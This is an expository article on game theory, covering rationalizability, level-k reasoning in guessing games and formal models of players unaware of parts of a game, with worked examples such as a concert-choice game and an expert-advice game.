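# Rationalizability and level-k reasoning in games with unaware players, and when it pays to disclose the game

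## Games, iterated reasoning and what it means to be unaware

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In its simplest form, a game lists the players, the strategies open to each of them, and each player's payoff from every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number measuring how much the player likes the result. The theory usually assumes that every player is aware of everything on this list. A smaller literature drops that assumption and studies players who are unaware of part of the game, meaning that some move, event or fact has never crossed their minds. Most of its ideas are adapted from ordinary game theory, so this section explains the ordinary ones first.

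A player seldom knows what the others will do, so she has a belief that assigns a probability to each of their possible strategies. A best reply to a belief is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given that belief. Game theorists call a player rational if she plays a best reply to her belief, whatever that belief is.

### Rounds of elimination

Rationality in this thin sense rules out little, but it rules out more when players expect it of one another. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out how much more. Bernheim assumes that players treat their opponents' choices as uncertain events and play best replies to their beliefs about them. He also assumes that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it,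 and so on without end. Under these assumptions, strategies can be eliminated in rounds. The first round removes every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief. The second removes every strategy that is a best reply only to beliefs that give some weight to strategies removed in the first. Later rounds continue in the same way, and the strategies left when a round removes nothing are the rationalizable ones.

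Here is a game small enough to solve by hand. Ann chooses a row and Ben a column at the same time. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Ben's.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 1 |
| **Middle** | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |

Right always gives Ben a payoff of 1. His payoffs from Left and Centre add up to 4 in every row, so tossing a coin to choose between them gives him 2 on average whatever Ann does. Therefore, whatever Ben believes, at least one of Left and Centre has an expected payoff of 2 or more, and Right is never a best reply. This round eliminates none of Ann's actions, because Top is best against Left, Middle against Centre and Bottom against Right.

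In round two Ann no longer expects Right. Bottom now gives her 1 for certain, while the payoffs from Top and Middle add up to 4 in each remaining column, so the same argument eliminates Bottom. Round three eliminates nothing. Top is a best reply to Left, Left to Middle, Middle to Centre, and Centre to Top, and this circle of beliefs can justify any of the four strategies at any depth of reasoning.

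The coin toss in that argument is a case of strict dominance. One strategy, or a random mixture of several, strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff against everything the opponents might do. In two-player games, deleting strictly dominated strategies round after round leaves exactly the rationalizable ones. With three or more players, the rationalizable set can be smaller under Bernheim's restriction that a player's beliefs should not link the choices of opponents who decide independently. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (Schipper and Zhou, 2024) follows most of the later literature in allowing linked beliefs, so that iterated deletion and rationalizability again agree at every round.

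Unlike rationalizability, Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in economics, requires the players' beliefs about each other to be correct. Suppose Ann plays Top because she expects Left, and Ben plays Left because he expects Middle. Both beliefs are defensible, but Ben's is wrong because Ann plays Top. In this game's only equilibrium, both players toss coins to choose between their two surviving strategies.

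Bernheim objects to equilibrium because rationality alone does not make players' beliefs correct. Correct beliefs need another source, such as a prior agreement or a convention that both sides recognize. He borrows a puzzle from Thomas Schelling about two people who must meet in New York without having arranged a place. Two natives tend to succeed by going to Grand Central Station, and two tourists by going to the Empire State Building. But a native and a tourist who know each other's habits have no obvious place to meet. Players who have only just discovered what game they are in seem to be in an even worse position.

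### Guessing two thirds of the average

Rationalizability often leaves a player with several strategies, sometimes all of them, which makes it hard to predict behavior in a laboratory. Level-k thinking came out of the need for more precise predictions. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked groups of 15 to 18 people in a classroom to each write down a number from 0 to 100. In some sessions, the person closest to two thirds of the average won 20 Deutschmarks, about $13, and everyone else got nothing for the round.

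Suppose a player expects the others to choose without much thought. Their average will be around 50, so she should say 33.3. If she expects them to say 33.3, she should say 22.2, and if she expects 22.2, she should say 14.8. Players who choose without much thought are level 0, and for k ≥ 1, a level-k player gives a best reply to level k − 1. As k rises, the numbers shrink towards 0, which is the only Nash equilibrium.

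Elimination also heads for 0, but from a different place. The average cannot exceed 100, so two thirds of it cannot exceed 66.7, and a guess above 66.7 looks foolish. If nobody guesses above 66.7, then guesses above 44.4 look foolish too, and then those above 29.6. After two steps elimination still allows everything up to 44.4, where level 2 names a single number. (Strictly speaking this is not rationalizability. With a fixed prize for the winner, a guess of 90 is never better than 66.7 and is sometimes worse, but a player who is sure that somebody else will win either way loses nothing by it. Nagel's elimination argument therefore needs weak dominance, a looser test than the strict kind.)

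In the first round of the two-thirds sessions, the average guess was 36.73. Nobody chose 0, and only about a tenth of the guesses were above 67. Almost half were close to 33.3 (level 1) or 22.2 (level 2), few fell between those values, and no more than a tenth were at level 3 or higher. Two thirds of 36.73 is about 24.5, so a level-2 guess would have done rather well and the equilibrium guess of 0 would have done badly.

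Nagel's sessions with a target of *four thirds* of the average are perhaps more informative. No guess there is even weakly dominated, so elimination rules nothing out. People still mostly guessed above 50, and the median was 66, close to the 66.7 that one step of reasoning from 50 gives. That is hard to explain unless many of them started from 50.

*Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) surveys this and later evidence, including contests with more than 7,500 newspaper readers. Across different targets, guesses cluster at one, two and three steps from 50. The survey also explains that level 0 is how a level-1 player imagines everyone else plays. Nobody has to actually play that way, and estimates usually find that few or no people do.

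### One procedure, two starting points

Rationalizability and level-k thinking are nearly the same procedure. For rationalizability, let R(0) contain all of a player's strategies, and let R(k+1) contain the best replies to any belief that puts all its weight on the opponents' R(k). For level-k thinking, fix one initial belief, called the anchor. L(1) contains the best replies to the anchor, and L(k+1) contains the best replies to any belief that puts all its weight on the opponents' L(k). The procedures differ only because level-k thinking starts from the anchor, which usually leaves one or a few choices at each level, while rationalizability allows every belief not yet ruled out.

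*Two Approaches to Iterated Reasoning in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2020) studies a game that shows how rationalizability differs from level-k reasoning. Two players each choose a whole number, say from 1 to 10. A player earns 1 by choosing exactly one less than the other, or if both choose 1, and otherwise earns nothing. The first round of elimination removes 10, which can never win. The second removes 9, and after m rounds the numbers from 1 to 10 − m remain. For level-k reasoning, suppose the anchor is that each player expects the other to choose 5, the average choice rounded down. Level 1 then plays 4, level 2 plays 3, level 3 plays 2, and every higher level plays 1. Two rounds of elimination therefore leave every number from 1 to 8, while level 2 selects only 3.

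Schipper and Zhou prove that a level-k choice always survives k rounds of elimination, whatever the anchor, but it may not survive later rounds. In the game between Ann and Ben, a level-1 Ann who assumes Ben chooses at random doesn't consider whether he would ever play Right. She plays Bottom, which has an expected payoff of 7/3, compared with 4/3 for either other row, but Bottom is eliminated in round two.

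Level-k choices also need not settle as k rises. Schipper and Zhou give a variant of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants to match and the other wants to mismatch. With a uniform anchor, the row player's choices run up, down, down, up, up as the level rises from 1 to 5, and the pattern then repeats. Every strategy in this game is rationalizable, so the sharp level-k predictions come from the anchor, which the theory does not specify. Schipper and Zhou also show that every rationalizable strategy is a level-1 choice for some anchor, so an analyst who picks the anchor after seeing the data can explain almost anything.

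A player's choice does not always show how deeply she reasoned. A player who says 3 in the undercutting game may be at level 2, or she may equally have followed the elimination argument for seven rounds, since 3 survives all seven. Brandenburger and colleagues conclude that the levels estimated from guessing games like Nagel's are weak evidence of how far people reason about each other's rationality.

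"Level 2" is ambiguous in another way, as Liu and Ziegler (2025) point out in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*. It may describe someone who cannot think any further, or someone who could but believes that her opponent won't. Crawford and colleagues lean towards the second explanation but admit that the evidence is not conclusive.

### What a past move gives away

When players move in turn, theorists draw the game as a tree. Each branching point is a decision for one player, each branch is a move, and the payoffs are at the ends. A player may not have seen everything that happened before her turn. Her information set is the set of points where, as far as she can tell, she might be. A strategy is then a plan that gives a move for each of her information sets, including those she never expects to reach.

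A player's earlier moves in a game tree are also evidence of what she plans to do next. Suppose Ann can take a sure $20 or give it up to play a coordination game with Ben. If both then aim for her favorite outcome, she gets $30. If both aim for his, she gets $10, and if they fail to coordinate, both get nothing. Ann gives up the $20. This makes sense only if she is hoping for the $30, so Ben should expect her to aim for her favorite outcome and do the same, rather than treat her choice as a mistake. This is forward induction, in which players infer each other's plans from the options already passed up. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, a survey of the field, contrasts it with backward induction, in which players assume only that others will behave rationally from now on. In forward induction, players assume that others have been rational so far, whenever their moves are consistent with that.

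### Unavailable, uncertain, unaware

A woman has to reach the far side of a bay by noon, and she takes the bus around the shore. Why doesn't she take the ferry?

If the ferry does not run in winter and she knows it, taking the ferry is not an available move, and her decision tree is complete without a branch for that move.

Perhaps she has heard of a ferry but is not sure whether it runs today. Standard game theory can model this easily. The tree starts with a chance event, and her information set contains both the point where the ferry runs and the point where it doesn't. She can assign a probability to the ferry running, or call the harbor. She can also wonder why a friend who has a timetable has said nothing.

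Or perhaps the possibility of a ferry has never occurred to her. She gives it no probability, not even zero, because giving it zero would mean she had considered it and ruled it out. She won't call the harbor, and she can't infer anything from her friend's silence, because she has no idea there is anything for him to mention.

She takes the bus in all three cases, so an observer cannot tell them apart. The cases differ in how the question "Did you think of the ferry?" affects her. If she knows that the ferry does not run, the question changes nothing. If she was already wondering whether it runs, she learns little from the question and would need a timetable. If she had never thought of the ferry, the question changes her problem at once by moving her from unaware to uncertain, although it contains no information about whether the ferry runs. In this literature, raising awareness means bringing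 a move, an event or a fact into another player's view of the game.

Schipper describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Everyday speech blurs the two ("I was aware of the red light" means that the driver *knew* it was red). One person can be in both conditions at once. In an example Schipper uses to compare formal models of unawareness, the owner of a firm worth $100 a share knows that a lawsuit might take $20 off the price, but cannot tell whether it will come. A potential buyer knows that an innovation might add $20, but cannot tell whether it will happen. Neither has ever thought of the other's event, and each knows that the other hasn't thought of theirs. The owner is therefore uncertain about the lawsuit and unaware of the innovation. He may suspect that he has failed to consider something, but he cannot know that he is unaware of *this innovation*,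 because he would need to have it in mind to know that.

Unawareness also differs from a low level of reasoning. Nagel's level-1 guessers knew every number they were allowed to write down but did not think far about the other players. The woman on the bus might reason about other people to any depth and still never think of the ferry. An ordinary game tree cannot represent her, because it assumes that every player has the same game in mind. Models of unawareness replace the single tree with a family of trees, some of which leave out branches that others contain.

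Now suppose the friend's own plans depend on how she travels. To predict what she will do, he has to work out what is sensible in the smaller game she thinks she is playing. If he mentions the ferry, she faces a larger game and can also treat his choice to mention it as evidence. How should they reason about the journey and each other when one of them is unaware of a move that the other knows about? And when does the friend gain by telling her about the ferry rather than letting her take the bus?

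## Modelling a player who does not know the whole game

To model the woman who has never thought of the ferry, it is not enough to draw her tree without that branch, even though she cannot take a ferry that has never occurred to her. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper explain why with an example about concerts in their 2009 working paper, *Dynamic unawareness and rationalizable behavior*. Their 2013 paper of the same title builds a more elaborate model, which much of the later literature uses.

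### The concert game

Two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Both would rather be together than apart, but player I prefers Bach and player II prefers Stravinsky. Player I chooses the row, and her payoff comes first.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Now add a Mozart concert.

| | Bach | Stravinsky | Mozart |
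|---|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Mozart** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |

Mozart is player II's best choice whatever player I does. If player I expects him there, her best reply is to go too. So when both players know the whole table, they meet at the Mozart concert, where she gets 2 and he gets 6.

Suppose the Mozart concert is in a distant town, and player II can get there only if player I first gives him her car. If she keeps it, he can use forward induction, as Ben did when Ann gave up her $20. Player I has passed up a payoff of 2, so she must be hoping for 3 at the Bach concert, and he goes there too. She can foresee this, so she keeps the car and gets 3.

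In the concert game, the Mozart concert is in town and player II is unaware of it. Player I can tell him about it or keep quiet, and then they choose concerts at the same time. The sequence of moves and the payoffs are the same as with the car. But if player I keeps quiet, player II doesn't know she could have told him anything, so he can't ask himself why she didn't. He thinks he is in the two-concert game, where she might reasonably go to either concert. If we simply cut his Mozart move from the tree, "no car" and "silence" look the same, and the tree cannot show why he draws an inference from "no car" but not from "silence".

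### A family of trees

Heifetz and colleagues begin with a full tree that contains every physically possible move, with payoffs at its ends. They then add smaller trees, made by cutting branches from the full one. Every end of a smaller tree must also be an end of the full tree, so that cutting branches never creates an outcome without a payoff. One tree is less expressive than another if it contains only some of the other's points. For some pairs of trees, neither is less expressive than the other. An example would be the trees of the owner who thinks only of a lawsuit and the buyer who thinks only of an innovation.

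The concert game needs two trees. The upper tree starts with player I's decision to tell player II about the Mozart concert or keep quiet. If she tells him, both players can choose any of the three concerts. If she keeps quiet, she can still choose any of the three, but player II can choose only Bach or Stravinsky. If she then goes to Mozart alone, both get 0. The lower tree is the two-concert game, with no earlier move by player I.

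Information sets link the trees. In an ordinary game, the information set at a point always contains that point. In this model, it may lie in a less expressive tree. If player I stays silent, play reaches a point in the upper tree, but player II's information set at that point lies in the lower tree. If player I tells him about the concert, his information set lies in the upper tree. An information set therefore represents both what a player knows and what he can think about.

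The links also show what each player believes about the other's view of the game. Player I sees the upper tree, including the link that takes player II to the lower tree if she stays silent, so she knows that he will then see only two concerts. At every position in the lower tree, the information set also lies in that tree, so player II believes that player I sees the same two concerts, that she believes the same of him, and so on.

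Seven conditions keep the information sets coherent:

- I0 (confinement): all the points in an information set belong to one tree, so a player always has a definite view of which game she is in.
- I1 (no delusion): if the information set lies in the tree where play stands, it includes the point that play has reached.
- I2 (introspection): a player would have the same information set at every point she considers possible, so she knows her own state of mind.
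- I3 (no divining and no expected forgetting): every later information set that a player can foresee lies in the tree she sees now.
- I4 (no imaginary actions): every move a player thinks she has is a move she really has.
- I5 (distinct names): moves at different information sets in a tree have different names, so "Bach after telling" and "Bach after silence" are two moves.
- I6 (perfect recall): a player remembers what she knew and what she did at each of her earlier turns.

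Most of these are the usual conditions for game trees, or extensions of them. The new one is I3. Suppose the woman on her way around the bay has to change buses halfway. The tree she has in mind includes the point where she stands at the stop and picks the next bus. I3 requires her information set at that point to lie in that same tree, which has no ferry. She can't expect to be aware of the ferry when she gets there, because that would mean having it in mind already. She also can't expect to have forgotten about the buses.

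Now suppose a poster at the stop advertises the ferry. In the full tree, her information set at the stop contains the ferry. I3 allows this because it restricts only what she anticipates, so the poster can surprise her even though she could not have planned for it.

The seven conditions also allow players to make mistakes about the game other than missing moves. To model unawareness alone, theorists add further conditions. The main one is that a player's view never contains more than the tree containing the current node.

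### Who owns a strategy?

Unlike a player in an ordinary game, player II cannot plan a move for each of his information sets, because until player I mentions Mozart, he cannot decide what he would do if she did. The analyst still needs to know what he would do, because player I's decision depends on it.

Heifetz and colleagues therefore treat a strategy as a list of answers to hypothetical questions. For each information set in each tree, the question is what the player would do if he considered the points in that set possible. The modeler supplies the answers as part of describing the situation, and the player might not understand some of the questions if asked now.

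In the concert game, a strategy for player II has two entries: which of three concerts he attends if player I tells him about the Mozart concert, and which of two he attends if she doesn't. He therefore has 3 × 2 = 6 strategies. A strategy for player I has four entries: whether to tell him, where to go after telling, where to go after keeping quiet, and where to go in the lower tree. This gives her 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 strategies. The last entry is the choice of player I as player II imagines her, someone who has never heard of the Mozart concert. No such person exists, but player II needs to predict what she will do.

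An unaware player forms beliefs about the other player's partial strategies. A partial strategy is the part of a strategy that covers one tree and all the trees reachable from it through players' limited views. If player I keeps quiet, player II forms beliefs about her two partial strategies for the lower tree, Bach and Stravinsky. He could not form beliefs about all 36 of her full strategies, since most of them differ only in moves he has never thought of. Player I sees the upper tree, so her beliefs cover all six of player II's strategies.

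As a result, the play a player imagines can differ from the play that happens. Suppose player I's list is to keep quiet and go to Bach in the full game, and to go to Stravinsky in the lower tree, while player II goes to Stravinsky if he hears nothing. In the game player II sees, they meet at the Stravinsky concert, but in the full game he sits there alone. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, distinguish the two by saying that strategies "reach" a point in a player's own tree, while a point "occurs" if the actual play passes through it.

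Even when a player understands the entries in her strategy for her later turns, Heifetz and colleagues prefer to read them as her present beliefs about what she will do, not quite as a plan. This is because a player whose view of the game has just grown may suspect that it will grow again and that she will then reconsider what to do.

### Randomizing over moves one has never thought of

Players can randomize in two ways. A mixed strategy is a single random draw of a whole strategy before play begins, while a behavior strategy is a separate random draw at each information set. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the choice between them makes no difference in ordinary games with perfect recall, because for every mixed strategy there is a behavior strategy under which play reaches each point of the tree with the same probability, whatever the other players do. Theorists rely on this result almost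 everywhere.

Mixed strategies are hard to interpret when players are unaware of some moves, because a player seems unable to randomize over moves she has never conceived of. Foo and Schipper therefore treat a mixed strategy as a conjecture about how she would play, and not necessarily as something she chooses. They prove that, with perfect recall, every mixed strategy still has an equivalent behavior strategy, but they need a stronger condition to rule out delusion than earlier papers used.

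Their counterexample shows why. Player 1 can go left, middle or right, and player 2 has never thought of right. After middle, player 2 chooses a or b, and if he chooses b, he then chooses a′ or b′. After right, he goes straight to the choice between a′ and b′. He can make sense of being there only by believing that player 1 went middle and that he himself chose b, so he remembers a choice he never made. Suppose he tosses a coin at the start to pick between the strategies (a, a′) and (b, b′). In the game he sees, a′ never follows b, so a matching behavior strategy would have to choose b′ for certain when he faces a′ or b′. But if player 1 goes right, the coin toss leads to a′ half the time, so no behavior strategy can match it after both middle and right.

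To exclude such cases, Foo and Schipper require that the tree a player sees contain a copy of the point play has actually reached, and that her information set include that copy. She may then miss part of what has happened, but she doesn't invent events.

Kuhn also proved the converse for ordinary games in which every decision offers at least two moves: if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavior strategy, the players have perfect recall. For games with unawareness, Foo and Schipper prove the converse only when each player's awareness stays constant along every path. The concert game meets that condition because player II moves only once on any path. The condition fails in a game where he moves, hears about a new option and then moves again.

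Even if awareness never shrinks, mixed and behavior strategies can be equivalent without perfect recall. In another of their examples, a player is unaware of two of her moves, M and m. Either would take her to a point where she discovers that both exist but can't tell which one she made, which violates perfect recall. But she can't choose a move she is unaware of, so she never reaches that point, and the equivalence still holds. Losing the result that equivalence implies perfect recall probably matters little in practice, since most textbooks prove only that perfect recall implies equivalence.

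### Augmented games and sequences of views

Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, represent the same situations differently, by separating awareness from information. They start from the augmented game, a game tree in which a label at each decision point lists the sequences of moves that the player there is aware of. A full model contains a set of augmented games, one of which represents the modeler's own view. It also contains a map from each decision point in each game to the game that the player there believes to be real, and to her information set in that game. In the concert game, the map would take player II's position after silence to his position in the two-concert game.

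This framework handles doubts about other people's awareness well. In one of Halpern and Rêgo's examples, A moves first and can go down or across. If she goes down, the game ends and each player gets 1. If she goes across, B can also go across, which gives A 0 and B 2, or go down, which gives A 2 and B 3. B knows about both of his moves, but A thinks that with probability p he is unaware that he can go down. Halpern and Rêgo represent her doubt as a chance move at the start of A's augmented game, which makes B aware or unaware. An unaware B can only go across. If an aware B would go down, A expects 2(1 − p) from going across, so she does it only if p is below one half. If p is higher, she goes down and gets 1, although both players in fact know the whole game.

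Halpern and Rêgo give a player a separate "local" strategy for each game she might believe she is playing. These strategies need not be related, because discovering a new move may completely change how she plays.

In *Games with Unawareness*, Feinberg (2020) builds the model from sequences of views, each represented by an ordinary game. One game represents what Alice sees, another what Alice thinks Bob sees, another what Alice thinks Bob thinks Alice sees, and so on. These games must satisfy four conditions. Alice considers Bob's view exactly when Bob is a player in the game she sees. She is aware of everything that she thinks Bob is aware of. She thinks Bob is right about what he himself sees. If a view leaves out a player, its payoffs must match those in the fuller game for some choice by the missing player.

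Feinberg uses the following game to show how much the higher views can matter. Here Alice chooses the column and Bob the row, and her payoff comes first.

| | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b1** | 0, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| **b2** | 3, 3 | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **b3** | 0, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |

The game's only equilibrium is a2 with b1, which gives each player 2. Both players know the whole table, but Alice believes that Bob has never thought of a3, and Bob knows that she believes this. She thinks he sees only the first two columns, where a1 with b2 is an equilibrium that gives both players 3. She therefore expects b2 and plays a3, hoping for 4. Bob anticipates this and plays b3. Alice ends up with 0 and Bob with 1, so both do worse than in the equilibrium of the full game. The only mistake is Alice's belief about what Bob has thought of.

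A mistake about awareness can also help both players. In another of Feinberg's examples, two people play a prisoner's dilemma ten times. Each knows that it is possible to defect but thinks the other is unaware of this. Defecting would reveal the option to the other player, and both would then defect until the end. So each plans to cooperate for nine rounds, earning 2 a round, and to defect in the tenth for 3, a total of 21. Both follow this plan, and each is surprised when the other also defects in the tenth round.

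Schipper, who helped build the model with the ordered trees, compares the frameworks using another of Feinberg's examples. Alice, a baker, has to deliver pastries to Bob's coffee shop and is unaware of roadwork on the way. In the trees of Feinberg and of Halpern and Rêgo, her information set may group "no roadwork" with "roadwork, and nobody told her". But she can't be wondering which is true if she has never thought of roadwork. Schipper concludes that such an information set represents what she would know if she were aware, not her actual state of mind. In his own model, her information set at that point lies in the tree without roadwork and can be read as her state of mind.

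Halpern and Rêgo agree that the usual reading of an information set fails in their trees. They define an information set by the signals a player has received, whether or not she can conceive of everything that might have caused them. Feinberg prefers sequences of views because each player then describes the situation as the modeler does, as a game with unawareness. The drawback is that the collection of views can be infinite, though it often reduces to a few cases, such as three in the game with a3.

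When a player discovers a chance event she had never considered, none of the frameworks specifies what probability she should give it. Halpern and Rêgo see no reason why awareness of an event should come with knowledge of how likely it is. Heifetz and colleagues also leave the probability open, as does Feinberg, although a modeler can add a rule for setting it.

### Suspecting that something is missing

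So far, the unaware players have not suspected that they were missing anything, but real people often do, like the firm's owner who thinks he may have overlooked something.

Halpern and Rêgo represent a player's suspicion that she is missing something by adding a "virtual move" to the game as she sees it. It stands for whatever she or somebody else might be able to do that she can't describe. If she has no idea what would follow, the branch ends with the payoffs she would expect. They compare this to a chess program that searches a few moves ahead and then evaluates the position instead of playing the game out. The virtual move may correspond to nothing in the real game, but it can still change what she does. A country that suspects its enemy of having some unknown weapon may be readier to make peace, and a person who expects to learn of new options may put off a decision.

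Heifetz and colleagues combine the idea with their ordered trees. In their example, player 1 can raise player 2's suspicion or leave her alone. If he leaves her alone, she chooses between two actions and never realizes that he could have made her suspicious. If he makes her suspicious, she sees a tree in which she can investigate and then choose either of her familiar actions or a third one called "something". If she investigates, she finds two new actions, and her information set moves to a tree that contains them. Before investigating, she knows that she may find something but cannot say what, so she does not foresee this tree.

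One player can therefore raise another's awareness only partially. Player 1 can make player 2 suspicious without telling her what she has missed, and in this example he does so without being explicitly aware of it himself.

### Is this just probability zero?

An economist may suspect that these trees are unnecessary, and that we could keep the ordinary game and have the unaware player give the event probability zero. A player who is certain that an event won't happen ignores it, just as a player who has never thought of it does.

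Heifetz and colleagues reply with an example in which a decision maker chooses between two policies, a0, which is right in state 0, and a1, which is right in state 1. An expert sees the state and the decision maker does not, but he can only send her the message "0" or "1". The wrong policy lowers each player's payoff by 1, and lying about the state lowers the expert's payoff by another 10. In the table, the decision maker's payoff comes first.

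| State and message | Policy a0 | Policy a1 |
|---|---|---|
| **State 0, "0"** | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **State 0, "1"** | 0, −10 | −1, −11 |
| **State 1, "0"** | −1, −11 | 0, −10 |
| **State 1, "1"** | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the decision maker is unaware of state 1, the true state is 1, and the expert truthfully sends "1". In the only state she can conceive of, this message is a lie that loses the expert 10 and could not have gained him anything. She concludes that he has behaved irrationally and keeps to a0, so each of them loses 1.

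Suppose instead that she has considered state 1 and given it probability zero. The message "1" surprises her too, but this time she can look for an explanation. Lying lowers the expert's payoff by 10, while the choice of policy changes it by only 1, so a rational expert sends "1" only in state 1. If she explains the message by the most rational behavior consistent with it, as players do under rationalizability in games played over time, she has to give up her belief that state 1 has probability zero. She switches to a1, and nobody loses anything. The two models therefore predict different actions after the same message.

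The probability-zero model can also explain why she stays with a0 if we assume that she gives state 1 probability zero and never changes her mind, whatever she hears. But then the expert could not help her by describing state 1, whereas an unaware decision maker might change her mind as soon as he described it.

The unaware decision maker could reason that *some* state must explain the message, but she has no reason to think of the right one. In a variant of the story, the message "1" leads her to imagine a state in which the expert gains by sending it and wants a1, while a0 is still better for her. She now thinks that the expert is rational and that his interests are opposed to hers, so she keeps to a0. This goes beyond unawareness, since she now has a false idea of the game. The general conditions I0 to I6 also allow this. The probability-zero model cannot represent it without a further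 change, because it gives her the correct description of state 1 from the start.

Heifetz and colleagues show that merging all the trees into one, with an opening chance move that selects the tree a player sees, does not produce an ordinary game. The points where a player has a certain state of mind may include some that she doesn't consider possible, and her available moves may differ between points. Her beliefs about the opening chance move would also have to jump from one tree to another during play, sometimes when nothing had contradicted her earlier view. Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating probabilities) does not allow such jumps in an ordinary game.

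A more general argument comes from Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, who showed in 1998 that the standard model of knowledge leaves no room for unawareness. The model consists of a set of possible states of the world. An event is the set of states in which it happens, and knowing an event is itself an event. Schipper gives a short proof from four assumptions:

- If you are unaware of something, you don't know it, and you don't know that you don't know it.
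- You never know that you are unaware of a particular thing.
- If you are unaware of something, you are also unaware of being unaware of it.
- You know whatever is true in every state.

Suppose that in some state the woman on the bus is unaware of the ferry. By the third assumption, she is also unaware that she is unaware of it. By the first, she then doesn't know that she doesn't know she is unaware of it. But by the second, she doesn't know in *any* state that she is unaware of the ferry. "She doesn't know she is unaware of the ferry" is therefore true in every state, so by the fourth assumption she knows it. This contradicts what followed from the first assumption, so there is no state in which she is unaware of the ferry, or of anything else.

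Heifetz and colleagues get around the 1998 result by using several sets of states, some less detailed than others. The ordered family of trees applies the same idea to games. The 1998 result concerns what a model can express, but it doesn't rule out an ordinary game that leads to the same behavior.

Feinberg shows that such a game often exists. For games in which all players move once, at the same time, he translates sequences of views into an ordinary game of incomplete information, where players are uncertain about the payoffs. Each view becomes a state. A player who sees a limited game becomes a type who is certain of a state with that game's payoffs. In that state, moves outside the limited game get payoffs that keep them from being best replies. The method of translation is the same whatever the payoffs are. The rationalizable strategies of the game with unawareness are exactly the equilibria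 of the translated game.

Feinberg's extended version of Nash equilibrium carries over less neatly. It requires players to behave the same way in any two views that represent the same game, including every level of what the players think about one another. In the translated game, those two views are different states, and players need not behave alike in both. The extended equilibria are therefore only some of the translated game's equilibria, and they match no concept already known for games of incomplete information. Picking them out would require comparing whole hierarchies of beliefs, which amounts to rebuilding the model with unawareness. Feinberg thinks the relation between unawareness and probability zero is still open to interpretation.

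Halpern and Rêgo translate games over time with unaware players into ordinary games. They join all the augmented games under an opening chance move and treat each player as a separate player for each game she may believe in, who cares only about payoffs in that game. The equilibria of this ordinary game correspond one to one to those of the original. The probabilities of the chance move can be anything above zero, so they don't represent anybody's beliefs.

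The objection is therefore right about much of the mathematics. An analyst who only needs to compute an equilibrium can often do so in an ordinary game by adding states or players. The objection is weakest when one player's move surprises another and needs explaining, because the decision maker in the expert's story can only consider explanations that involve states she can conceive of.

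## Rationalizability when awareness can change during play

When player I tells player II about the Mozart concert, he gets a new move to consider. He also learns something about her, because she could have kept quiet. Heifetz and colleagues argue that he should use this information, since they find it implausible that a player who is made aware of something relevant by another player would dismiss it as an accident. He should ask why she told him, reconsider her earlier moves, and work out what she is likely to do next.

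Ordinary game theory already has a solution concept for players who reason like this. Pearce introduced it in 1984 as extensive-form rationalizability, and recent papers call it strong rationalizability. It applies to games played over time and assumes that players explain each move they observe by the highest degree of rationality consistent with it. This is one way to formalize forward induction.

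Ann's choice between $20 and a coordination game shows how much a player can learn by asking why he was told about a game. Suppose Ben has never heard of the coordination game, and Ann can either keep quiet and take $20 or tell him about the game and play it. If she tells him, Ben can infer that she gave up the $20 to aim for the outcome that gives her $30, so he aims for it too. Ann tells him because she foresees this.

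### Beliefs and rationality at an information set

Heifetz and colleagues extend Pearce's concept to their ordered families of trees. They start with belief systems. A belief system gives a player one belief for each of her information sets, in every tree. Each belief assigns probabilities to the other players' partial strategies for the tree in which that information set lies. The beliefs must satisfy two conditions:

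- At each information set, the player gives probability one to strategies of the others that allow play to get there.
- If one information set comes before another in the same tree, she derives the later belief from the earlier one by Bayes' rule whenever possible.

If a player was certain that play would never reach a later information set, Bayes' rule does not determine her belief once play gets there. She then forms a new belief, which must still be consistent with what she has seen.

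The condition about Bayes' rule connects only information sets in the same tree. When a player discovers a new move halfway through a game, her next information set lies in a more expressive tree, so the condition doesn't connect it to her earlier ones. For example, the woman on her way around the bay reads a poster about the ferry when she changes buses. At home she had no beliefs about whether her friend would mention the ferry, so she has nothing to update. At the bus stop she can ask for the first time why he never mentioned it, and she needs a new belief to answer.

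Given a belief system, a strategy is rational at an information set if the strategy itself prevents play from reaching that set, or if the player cannot raise her expected payoff by changing her moves there or at later information sets. She calculates this payoff in the tree she sees, so an unaware player can be rational at every information set and still do badly in the full game.

In their 2009 working paper, Heifetz and colleagues also give a more local test, which they find more natural for players who may discover new moves and reconsider. It applies even at information sets that the player's own strategy rules out, and it checks only whether changing the move there would help her, given her later moves. They prove that both tests lead to the same plans of action, and so to the same predictions about what players do. A plan of action is a strategy without its entries for the information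 sets that the strategy itself rules out.

### The rounds of the procedure

Let B(1) contain all of a player's belief systems, and let S(1) contain every strategy that is rational at all her information sets for at least one belief system in B(1). For k ≥ 1, the procedure continues as follows:

- B(k+1) contains the belief systems in B(k) that meet a further requirement at each information set. If some of the opponents' strategies in S(k) allow play to get there, the player must give probability one to strategies in S(k).
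- S(k+1) contains every strategy that is rational at all the player's information sets for at least one belief system in B(k+1).

At an information set in a less expressive tree, the requirement applies to the parts of the S(k) strategies that cover that tree. A strategy is strongly rationalizable if it belongs to S(k) for every k.

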